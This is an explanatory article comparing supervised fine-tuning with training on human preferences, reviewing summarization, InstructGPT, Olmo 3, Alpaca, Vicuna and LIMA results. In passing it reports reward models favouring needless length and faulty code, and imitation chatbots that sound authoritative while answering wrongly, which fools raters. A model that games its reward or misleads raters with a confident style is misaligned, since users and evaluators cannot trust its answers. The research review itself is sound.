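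A model trained on human examples can make fewer mistakes than any of the people who wrote them. Suppose three writers each get a different tenth of the facts wrong. At least two of them are right about any given fact, so a model that learned to give the most common answer would make no mistakes. Imitation can therefore average out individual mistakes, but it cannot correct a weakness that most of the writers share. The likelihood objective also does not reward a response for being better than all the demonstrations.

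In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labelers gave a perfect overall score to 23 per cent of the summaries that Reddit users had written, 20 per cent of those from a supervised model trained to imitate them, and 45 per cent of those from a model trained on human feedback. The supervised model roughly matched the Reddit users, and the model trained on feedback did much better than both. But Reddit users summarizing their own posts are not the best available writers, and the labelers came from the same pool whose choices had trained the reward model.

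It is also unclear whether comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. Meta collected 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons, a ratio of about 1 to 50. Touvron and colleagues praise reinforcement learning for saving time and money, but they don't report what the same budget would have achieved with demonstrations from better writers. Stiennon and colleagues say they could not afford to collect an equivalent set of high-quality demonstrations. Touvron and colleagues also suggest that RLHF is the fundamental reason language models now write better than human annotators on some tasks, but they did not test this hypothesis.

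### Learning what to avoid

Unlike demonstrations, comparisons show a model what not to do as well as what to do. Goldberg uses learning theory to explain that a learner that sees only correct examples depends on the teacher to choose informative ones. A careless or hostile teacher can leave out the examples that would reveal a mistaken rule. If the learner can try its own answers and is told truthfully whether they are right, the teacher can no longer hide the mistake.

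Suppose every demonstrated answer to a medical question is accurate and five paragraphs long. The model could learn from these examples that answers should be accurate or that they should be long, and more examples of the same kind would not show which rule matters. If the model writes an accurate two-paragraph answer and raters like it as much as an accurate long one, the model can learn from that comparison that the length was incidental.

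Goldberg found this argument convincing but thought the danger of teaching a model to invent facts might matter more, since careless demonstrations may not mislead a model in practice. SFT does give some negative feedback, but when the demonstration has "fired", it lowers the probability of the synonym "sacked" just as it does that of "promoted".

Comparisons can distinguish "sacked" from "promoted" as replacements for "fired". When one summary uses "fired" and the other "sacked", raters will choose each about equally often, and the reward model will learn similar scores for both. When one uses "promoted", most raters who have read the post will reject it. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on a comparable error by swapping the roles of the people in a summary. The larger version of the model preferred the original summary 97.2 per cent of the time. They also had labelers improve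 summaries with as few changes as possible. The reward model preferred the improved version 82.8 per cent of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people did (84.1 per cent).

Each comparison provides much less information than a demonstration. Choosing between two responses answers one yes-or-no question, whereas a 200-token demonstration supplies a target for each of 200 predictions. The choice also doesn't show which parts of a response were good or bad, a problem Goldberg calls credit assignment. Ziegler and colleagues got a little more information from each judgment by offering four texts instead of two, which also spread the time spent reading the prompt over more responses. A model that cannot yet follow instructions therefore learns the basics much faster from demonstrations, and comparisons become more useful once the remaining improvements are hard to demonstrate.

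### Using data of mixed quality

A comparison can be useful even when neither response is good. If a rater would give one essay 3 out of 10 and another 4, SFT on the better essay teaches the model to write at the level of a 4. A reward model trained on the comparison can learn what made that essay better, such as a clearer structure, and give a higher score to an essay with more of that quality. This works only if the reward model's scores remain accurate for essays better than those in its training data.

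Rafailov and colleagues argue that a coding assistant should recognize common mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write like the rare programmers who avoid them. Similarly, if half of all people believe a myth, the model should know about it without repeating it in half of its answers on the subject. Removing every mistake and myth from the training data would leave the model less able to recognize them.

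Training data can include judgments of quality without comparisons. In *Introspective X Training* (2026), a language model reads each training document, writes short critiques and scores it from 1 to 5 on qualities such as style, expertise and accuracy. The model being trained then learns from the text and this feedback together. In the 70/30 example, each demonstration could be labelled good or sloppy. A model that matched the labelled data perfectly would then write well whenever the prompt included the "good" label, even with only ordinary likelihood training.

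These labels still require someone or something to judge quality, and the judgments can be wrong. For example, the general scoring guide in *Introspective X Training* probably led to scores that were too high for conventional, neatly structured code. The argument from mixed data therefore supports adding information about quality, and a comparison is only one way to record it.

### A test of comparisons against imitation

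Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested when this information helps. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, used language models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. For each task they had pairs of texts, one better than the other, and they fine-tuned models in two ways:

- The imitation model learned to reproduce the better text in each pair, using the likelihood loss.
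- The preference model learned to give the better text a higher score, using the same loss as a reward model.

Both models then ranked new texts, the imitation model by the average log-probability of each text's tokens and the preference model by the score it assigned to each text.

The preference models did much better on three tasks that Askell and colleagues classed as graded, and their lead tended to grow with model size. One of these tasks used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons between summaries, with 64,000 for training and 29,000 for testing. In the others, the models had to choose the most sensible continuation of a described event or the more pleasant of two situations. The two methods did about equally well on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as predicting the last word of a passage or judging whether an action was morally acceptable.

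The largest right-or-wrong test used computer code. Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions and had language models write new versions from only a description of what each function should do. Automatic tests showed which versions worked. The imitation models trained on working code, and the preference models trained on pairs of working and faulty code. For each new function, both kinds of model ranked 100 attempts. The top-ranked attempt was about as likely to work under either method. Some preference models chose worse when they had more attempts to pick from, which suggests that they mistakenly gave a few faulty programs high scores.

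Askell and colleagues explain the pattern by a tradeoff in imitation learning. When quality comes in degrees, developers can train on only the very best examples and have little data, or train on more examples and imitate weaker work. The preferred summary in a pair may still be mediocre, for example, while working code is always worth imitating. Supervised transfer learning likewise did best on tasks with one correct label.

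Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds of task is not sharp. Code either passes its tests or doesn't, but it can also be more or less readable. The continuation task counts as graded, although its data mark one ending as correct. A language model wrote all the wrong endings, so a preference model could have learned to detect machine-written text, while an imitation model trained only on correct endings could not. The other two graded tasks don't have this problem.

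The lack of any benefit on right-or-wrong tasks may not hold generally either. Askell and colleagues cite a study of maths problems in which a model trained to recognize correct solutions gained more from extra data than an imitation model did. They suggest that their own imitation models were harder to beat because those models were trained on millions of Python files, while the other study used thousands of maths problems.

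More importantly, this experiment tested how well models rank text, not how well they write it. An imitation model may be poor at telling which of two summaries is better and still write good ones. Askell and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in line with the preference model that supplies its rewards, but they did not train policies on these tasks. Their results show that comparisons contain information about quality that imitation misses, but not how much that information would improve a model's writing.

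### When raters lack expertise

Training on human preferences assumes that raters can tell which response is better. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) objects that non-experts' preferences cannot certify expert quality. A rater who doesn't know medicine may need as long to check a medical answer as to research and write one. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) says that tired annotators also produce poor labels, and that unmonitored annotators tend to choose at random to save effort.

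Askell and colleagues may have run into this limit. Contractors compared responses from models of different sizes, and their preference for larger models grew steadily up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were equally capable, and think the contractors, who had only simple instructions and a reason to work fast, could no longer see the difference.

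Experts also disagree about some kinds of writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) cites a study of creative writing in which expert raters reached a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the raters were choosing between two equally common options, they would agree about 80 per cent of the time. A model can learn from that much agreement, although some of the remaining differences may be matters of taste that expertise would not settle.

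The less reliably raters choose the better response, the weaker the training signal. In the 70/30 example, a difference of 1 point in reward means that raters choose the good response 73 per cent of the time. If they chose it only 55 per cent of the time, the difference would shrink to 0.2 points, and with β still at 0.5, training would raise the share of good responses from 70 to 78 per cent instead of 94.5. If they chose the sloppy response 55 per cent of the time, perhaps because it looked more confident, training would lower the share of good responses to 61 per cent. A smaller β would strengthen the effect of a weak preference, whether it was correct or mistaken.

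Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful for tasks in which good demonstrations take great skill or time. They left open what to do when people can't easily judge the results, but suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate them. *Aligning Autoresearch* instead uses texts that experts have already written. It trains a model to write scoring guides that give expert texts higher marks than a language model's attempts, then uses the guides as a reward. The experts' work serves as a standard, which the policy doesn't have to copy word for word.

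## Experiments that compare supervised and preference training

Researchers have to train one model on demonstrations alone and another on both demonstrations and human comparisons, then ask people which model's output they prefer, to find out how much the comparisons improve a model's writing. Ideally, both models would start from the same base model, train on the same prompts and require the same amount of human work. In OpenAI's studies of summaries and InstructGPT, the two best-known experiments of this kind, the models started from the same base model, but the prompts and the amount of human work differed.

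### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million Reddit posts with summaries down to 123,169, about two-thirds of which concerned relationships. They held back about 5 per cent for testing and fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on the posters' summaries. They then used 64,832 human comparisons and RLHF to train policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. OpenAI reports that about 80 contractors made the comparisons.

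In the main test, labelers saw a model's summary and the poster's own, and chose the better one. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61 per cent of these comparisons, while an SFT model ten times larger won only 43 per cent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that labelers would choose the smaller model's summary about 67 per cent of the time if they compared the two directly. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won about 70 per cent of its comparisons with the posters' summaries.

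In one example, a 20-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, at the beach. The SFT model's summary mentions the date, the beach and the request for advice. The other model's summary adds that this is his first date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. It also ends with "Thanks!", which adds length but no information.

The models differed in more than their training objective. Reinforcement learning doesn't need reference summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could also use posts whose summaries had failed their filter, for a total of 287,790 posts, more than twice as many as they had for SFT. The SFT models made only one pass over their data. More passes helped InstructGPT's SFT models, but InstructGPT's dataset was only about a tenth as large, so more passes might not have helped here. Stiennon and colleagues also trained the SFT models at lower numerical precision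 by mistake. They estimate that the effect was smaller than that of a 20 per cent difference in model size, which is far too small to explain why an SFT model ten times larger did worse.

The largest difference was that the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, while Reddit users had written their summaries for free. A fair test would have had labelers spend the same hours writing better demonstrations. The experiment shows that comparisons can add a lot to free demonstrations of mixed quality, but not that they are better than demonstrations that take as much labeler time.

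### How much of the improvement was length?

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the models trained on feedback learned to write about as much as the length limit allowed. A longer summary can contain more of the post, but it isn't better for a reader who wants a shorter one. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length by fitting a formula to the labelers' choices:

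P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + b ln[length(A)/length(B)])

Here s is a score for the model that wrote each summary, and b measures how strongly length affects the choice. If both summaries have the same length, the logarithm is zero and only the difference between the models' scores remains.

With this correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the posters fell from 70 to 65 per cent. On the formula's scale, its lead fell from 0.85 to 0.62. Length therefore explained about a quarter of that lead, and it also explained about a third of the gap between this model and the SFT model of the same size. The model trained on feedback did better than the SFT model at every length, so most of the improvement must have another cause.

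The correction may remove some real improvement, since the extra words often contained useful information. But some of the extra length came from a fault in the reward model, which led reinforcement learning to encourage longer summaries even in some cases where people preferred shorter ones. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6 per cent of the time.

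### A test on news articles

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their Reddit models on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without training them further. Labelers rated these summaries from 1 to 7:

| Source of the summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, with SFT on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
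| 6.7B model, with SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B model, trained on feedback about Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B base model, with examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, with SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |

Of the two models fine-tuned on Reddit posts, the one trained on feedback scored 0.84 points higher. Its summaries were 48 characters longer on average, but length explains little of the gap. Among the SFT model's summaries, each extra 100 characters was associated with a rating only 0.38 points higher, so 48 characters would add about 0.2 points. The SFT model also scored slightly below the base model, which suggests that learning to imitate Reddit users did not help it summarize news.

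The models with SFT on news summaries did better than either, although their summaries were also much longer. Stiennon and colleagues expect their own model would have scored higher if its summaries had been longer. They could not test this properly because its summaries overlapped very little in length with those of the news models.

T5 learned by imitating the reference summaries, yet labelers rated its summaries higher. This shows that an SFT model can do better than its demonstrations, although these demonstrations were poor. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which labelers had rated the article's opening sentences at least 3 points above the reference. In 13, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, the reference contained information not in the article. T5 copied heavily from the articles, which probably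 helped it avoid such additions.

Ordinary SFT already produced news summaries that labelers liked. Training on human feedback made the most difference when the only demonstrations came from another kind of text.

### The three stages of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for, which was mostly open-ended writing. They trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters in three stages:

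| Stage | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | Work by contractors on each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | Write a response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rank four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | None |

Ranking saves time because each ranking contains many comparisons. A contractor who ranks four responses produces 6 pairwise comparisons, and one who ranks nine produces 36.

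Contractors compared the models' responses to prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. GPT-3 did worst, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, then the SFT model, and the models trained with RLHF did best. To get the best from GPT-3 without fine-tuning, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the customer's request, and they used the text that earned GPT-3 the highest score from the reward model. Among the 175-billion-parameter models, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, to GPT-3 with the chosen prompt in 71 per cent, and to the SFT model in 73.4 per cent. The results were similar for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 itself.

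In the best-known result, contractors preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. This shows that fine-tuning as a whole can matter more to users than a hundredfold increase in size. It does not isolate the effect of training on human preferences, because the small model had gone through both SFT and RLHF.

The comparison with the SFT model is a closer test of preference training, but the two models were trained on different kinds of prompts. Contractors wrote 89 per cent of the SFT prompts, whereas customers supplied 80 per cent of the prompts for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning and testing. Many of the SFT prompts also repeated one instruction with different sets of worked examples, so there were fewer than 13,000 distinct tasks. The median prompt length was 283 tokens for SFT, 64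 for the reward model and 62 for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT may therefore have beaten the SFT model partly because it was trained on more short requests from customers.

Training the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT also took about 12 times as much computation as training the SFT model. The comparison would have been fairer if Ouyang and colleagues had put the same extra labour and computation into a second SFT model, trained on demonstrations for the customers' prompts.

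InstructGPT did worse than other models on some measures. It invented information more often than the SFT model when working from a supplied text, and some versions did worse than GPT-3 on academic benchmarks. On prompts chosen to provoke offensive text, the SFT model was the least toxic model, but raters liked its responses least and thought they followed poorly from the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many of these responses were very short or incoherent.

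### What better-matched demonstrations explain

The comparison with FLAN and T0 helps separate the effect of relevant demonstrations from the effect of preferences. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of these collections of academic tasks. They kept the version of each model that their reward model scored highest, so these models also benefited indirectly from human comparisons.

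Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78 per cent of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79 per cent. But both versions also lost to the SFT model, which was trained on only about 13,000 demonstrations. The FLAN version won 29.8 per cent of these comparisons, and the T0 version won 26.8 per cent. Replacing academic tasks with a much smaller number of relevant demonstrations therefore produced a large improvement, even without training on human comparisons.

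The Bradley-Terry model gives a rough way to compare the two steps. It converts a win rate w into a difference in score of ln[w/(1 − w)]:

| Step | Win rate for the later model | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| From FLAN data to OpenAI's demonstrations | 70.2% | 0.86 |
| From T0 data to OpenAI's demonstrations | 73.2% | 1.00 |
| From OpenAI's demonstrations to InstructGPT | 73.4% | 1.02 |

By this measure, better-matched demonstrations account for about half of the improvement over FLAN and T0, and the later stages account for the other half. The share due to preferences alone may be smaller, because the later stages also used more prompts from customers.

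Combining the two steps gives a predicted win rate for InstructGPT over the FLAN version of 87 per cent, but the measured rate was 78 per cent, possibly because people care about different things in different comparisons. A model that ignores the request loses to any model that follows it, and improving the winner's style further makes little difference. The estimate of one half is therefore approximate.

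This result also limits what critics of SFT can conclude from FLAN and T0. According to Ouyang and colleagues, those datasets lean towards fixed answers and lack the variety of real requests. A model trained on them may write poor stories because it has seen few stories, regardless of any problems with the likelihood objective.

### Did the raters reward their own preferences?

In the Reddit experiment, the same pool of labelers provided the training comparisons and judged the final outputs. Training a model to please a group of people will probably make the group like its output more. The SFT model had learned from Reddit users who had never seen the labelers' instructions. The result might therefore reflect a better match between the training data and the judges, which better demonstrations could also have provided.

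Stiennon and colleagues checked the labelers' judgments against their own. In the main test, researchers and labelers agreed 73 per cent of the time, as often as labelers agreed with each other. This makes it unlikely that the model had merely learned the personal tastes of a few contractors. But the researchers had selected and trained the labelers, so the agreement does not show that other readers would make the same choices.

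The objection is weaker for InstructGPT. The same team of contractors wrote the demonstrations and ranked the responses, so the SFT model could also learn what the judges wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also hired separate labelers who had contributed no training data and had not taken the screening test. They ranked the models in much the same order as the original contractors did, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often.

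In a second check, Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted choices with 72.4 per cent accuracy for contractors in the training groups and 69.6 per cent for those in the remaining group. If the models had learned mainly personal tastes, accuracy should have fallen much further for new people. But the held-out labelers came from the same suppliers as the others, and the original contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, so the checks do not establish that the preferences hold for people in general.

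A more recent study used judges with no connection to the training data. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, surveyed 107 volunteers, of whom 50 came from a university class on deep learning and 57 from the technology industry. Neither the volunteers nor the people running the survey knew which method had produced each response. The models had trained on one of two datasets, which contained artificial conversations between students and tutors or film reviews. The volunteers' choices divided as follows:

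| Method | Tutoring | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| COALA | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| DPO | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| SFT | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| ORPO | 15.5% | 20.1% |

COALA is Feng and Pilanci's own method, which leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small network on top of it to recognize preferred responses. ORPO is a preference method that depends less than DPO on earlier SFT. Among the choices that went to DPO or SFT, DPO received 63 per cent for tutoring and 67 per cent for film reviews. ORPO did slightly worse than SFT on tutoring, so training on preferences does not guarantee an improvement.

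A simple rule, rather than a person, chose the better response in the tutoring data. It treated the tutor's first reply to a student's question as preferred and the tutor's next reply as rejected, because the first usually answered the question more directly. The volunteers preferred DPO to SFT even though their own choices had not trained the model. This suggests that training on comparisons can help even when people didn't make them, provided that the rule selects for something people value.

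Feng and Pilanci also found that DPO often failed to beat a large SFT model unless it started from an SFT model. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, DPO on the tutoring data took about 3.6 times as much computation as SFT.

### Replacing the human raters

Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, so it is hard to test many training methods. AlpacaFarm, a test bed that Stanford University researchers released in 2023, made such experiments much cheaper to run and repeat by using language models to imitate human raters. The researchers also checked their main results with people, who compared a 7-billion-parameter model with an older, larger OpenAI model. They preferred the smaller model's responses 44 per cent of the time after it was trained with SFT and 55 per cent after PPO. This agreed with the earlier finding that reinforcement learning from preferences could improve on SFT.

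Developers can now collect preference comparisons without any human judges. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models and released the data and code for every stage. The researchers also tested SFT and DPO on the same responses, which removes one of the main weaknesses of earlier experiments.

They began with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning. For each prompt in a new set, they took one response from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, and one from Qwen3 0.6B, a much weaker model from the same family. One copy of their model went through further SFT on the strong model's responses. Another went through DPO, with the strong model's response as the preferred one in every pair. Their scores were:

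| Test | Before | After more SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME 2025) | 58.8 | 52.8 | 66.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 67.0 | 55.1 | 72.6 |
| Knowledge of many subjects (MMLU) | 76.1 | 72.6 | 75.5 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 79.7 | 76.0 | 75.2 |

Further SFT lowered scores on all ten tests. DPO raised them on seven and lowered them on three, including IFEval, where the drop was slightly larger than with SFT. The strong responses were therefore poor examples to imitate but useful when the model could learn from how they differed from worse ones.

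Ettinger and colleagues suggest that further SFT failed because the new responses were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. If so, SFT might still have worked with better demonstrations, but the result shows that comparisons can improve a model when a developer has run out of demonstrations worth copying. This is an advantage because good demonstrations become harder to find as models improve.

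The experiment provides little evidence about human preferences. No one judged the responses, because the larger model's answer was assumed to be better. Most of the tests also have answers that a computer can check. The experiment therefore supports training on comparisons, but it doesn't show whether DPO improves a model's advice or stories.

### Chat scores at each stage

The results for Olmo 3 on AlpacaEval 2.0 are more relevant to advice and stories, although a language model again acts as the judge. Ettinger and colleagues trained two kinds of model, one that answers directly (Instruct) and one that first reasons at length (Think). Both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, with rewards from automatic checkers and a language model. After a correction for length, their win rates were:

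| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, 7B | 21.8% | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Instruct, 32B | 42.2% | 69.7% | 59.8% |
| Think, 7B | 43.9% | 50.6% | 52.1% |
| Think, 32B | 69.1% | 78.6% | 69.1% |

The gains from DPO were largest for the Instruct models, at more than 20 points for each size. The DPO stage still improved models that had already gone through SFT on more than two million examples, compared with the 13,000 that Ouyang and colleagues used. These are not controlled comparisons of methods, because each stage added new data and built on the one before.

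The objection about raters applies here too, because some of the comparisons for the Instruct models came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, and a language model also judged the final responses. Training may have taught Olmo 3 to write in a way that such models rate highly. Ettinger and colleagues noticed that the preferred responses in their data tended to be much longer. For chat and longer conversations, they kept only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. In informal tests, they almost always preferred the resulting model's shorter answers, even though it did worse on some maths benchmarks.

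In a separate experiment, Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Think model with different combinations of the later stages. The average over ten tests was 70.1 after SFT alone, 71.9 after SFT and reinforcement learning, 72.7 after SFT and DPO, and 74.1 after all three. Each figure comes from a single run, so the 0.8-point difference between DPO and reinforcement learning may be due to chance. Still, the average was higher when reinforcement learning followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly, which suggests that the model learned partly different things from the two stages.

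The later stages also made some results worse. On a set of safety tests, the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 92.1 after SFT, 88.9 after DPO and 89.5 after reinforcement learning. The larger Think model gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from DPO, then lost them all during a long run of reinforcement learning, while its score for following precise instructions rose from 80.6 to 93.8.

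## How far chatbots get by copying a stronger chatbot

Olmo 3 went through two more stages of training after SFT, but in the spring of 2023 several research teams had stopped at SFT. They trained their models on the output of OpenAI's chatbots, which was a cheap source of demonstrations. These imitation models looked like a direct test of whether SFT is enough, because the teams trained no reward model and used no reinforcement learning. Even so, the models came close to the chatbots they copied in early tests.

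### Alpaca and Vicuna

To build Alpaca, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 instructions and responses that people had written. They showed samples to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and had it produce 52,000 new instructions and responses for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta, on this data, which took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared responses from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred Alpaca's response in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89.

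The result surprised the team, who acknowledged that the test was limited. Alpaca seemed to make up facts more often than the model it copied. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which stopped being the capital in 1974.

About two weeks later, LMSYS, a group of researchers at several universities, described a larger model in *Vicuna* (2023). They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Training cost about $300. GPT-4 gave each model a mark out of 10 on each of 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92 per cent of ChatGPT's.

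The 92 per cent figure makes the two models look closer than they were. GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to the original LLaMA on more than 90 per cent of questions, but LLaMA scored 513 points to Vicuna's 694, or 74 per cent as many. A model could therefore lose nearly every comparison and still earn about three-quarters of the winner's points. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

The group published more thorough tests that June, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). On MT-bench, GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions and their follow-ups. In Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

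| Model | MT-bench (out of 10) | Arena rating | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (base model) | 2.61 | 826 | 47.0 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.53 | 930 | 48.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 6.39 | 1061 | 52.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (from OpenAI) | 7.94 | 1130 | 70.0 |

A 69-point difference in Arena rating means users would choose GPT-3.5 over Vicuna about 60 per cent of the time. Vicuna closed 77 per cent of the gap between its base model and GPT-3.5 in users' votes and 71 per cent on MT-bench, but only 22 per cent on MMLU. It was weakest at coding, maths and extracting information from a text. Its average mark fell by 0.85 points on follow-up questions, compared with 0.26 for GPT-3.5.

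### What the raters missed

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, examined this difference between people's ratings and test scores. They fine-tuned base models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of this text came from ShareGPT, and the rest from a published collection of ChatGPT's answers and from public chat servers. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70 per cent of the imitation models' responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

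On automatic tests, the same training brought no improvement over the base model, and some scores fell. This was true of general knowledge, programming and factual questions, and adding more of ChatGPT's output did not help. A revised version of the paper, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), reports the same for school maths. It also compares this broad imitation with training on ChatGPT's output for a single task. The results for the 13-billion-parameter model were:

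| Training | Natural Questions (facts) | News summaries (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20 | 27.3 |
| Broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| Imitation of the one task | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 39.9 |

On the factual questions, training on 6,000 examples in the style of the test closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. On summarization, training on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 other passages closed half of the gap. Copying worked reasonably well for a task that the data covered closely but did little for tasks that the data hardly covered.

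Some of the drop from 20 to 15 may come from answer format. Natural Questions only accepts answers that match the reference exactly, so a model trained to chat can be marked wrong for giving the right name inside a sentence. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between conversational training data and this kind of test. Part of the gain from imitating the one task may also come from learning the expected answer format. Format is a less likely explanation for the lack of improvement on MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option.

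The crowd workers missed the weakness because the imitation models had learned to write like ChatGPT:

| Measure | Base model | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

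The last column compares ChatGPT with itself on the same prompts, so it shows roughly how a perfect copy would score. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model answered a question about how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, another reinforcement learning technique. Both wrote an opening paragraph, a numbered list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was wrong throughout. A rater who doesn't know the subject would have to spend a long time checking the answers to tell which was better. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', though GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

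Some of what the models copied was useful. They followed instructions much better than their base models did, and their output became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's text.

### Was preference training the missing ingredient?

Gudibande and colleagues attributed the gap between ChatGPT and the imitation models mainly to their base models, although ChatGPT had also gone through RLHF and the imitation models had not. Crowd workers' ratings soon stopped rising as the amount of imitation data grew, but both the ratings and the test scores kept rising with the size of the base model. ChatGPT had learned far more in pretraining than LLaMA had, and the imitation data was about a thousandth of the size of a pretraining dataset. Training a model to copy answers that depend on facts it lacks may even teach it to guess, as Schulman and Goldberg had warned.

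The 2023 version called imitation "a false promise". In the milder revised version, imitation falls short in many ways but works very well for developers who already have a strong base model and want to avoid paying for demonstrations.

The study gives little support to the case for training on human preferences, because ChatGPT and its imitators differed both in their base models and in whether they had trained on human judgments. Only a comparison of models with the same base could separate the two effects. Gudibande and colleagues mention that ChatGPT could also have supplied feedback for reinforcement learning, but they did not try this. The imitators lacked knowledge and skill at coding and maths, and earlier evidence gives little reason to expect RLHF to supply these. Some versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on academic benchmarks.

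The imitation models' good ratings are equally weak evidence against preference training. The responses they copied came from a chatbot already trained with RLHF, so the imitation models gained some of RLHF's benefits indirectly.

### A thousand examples from people

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) made a stronger case for SFT without copying a chatbot. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples. They wrote 200 themselves and took 50 from an academic collection of tasks and 750 from websites where people ask questions, explain how to do things or share stories. They wanted varied prompts but responses in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

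"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" introduced and tested the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for the later training.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts and could call a pair equal:

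| Compared with | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In separate tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, using up to 16 times as many examples from one website made no clear difference, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average score by half a point on a six-point scale.

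The most persuasive result came from adding conversations to the training data. LIMA's original 1,000 examples had only one turn each, and the model failed to do what the user asked in 15 of 42 turns of live conversation. Zhou and colleagues then trained a new version with 30 conversations added. It failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45 to 76 per cent. Thirty conversations are too few to teach a model how people talk, so the base model must already have learned most of that.

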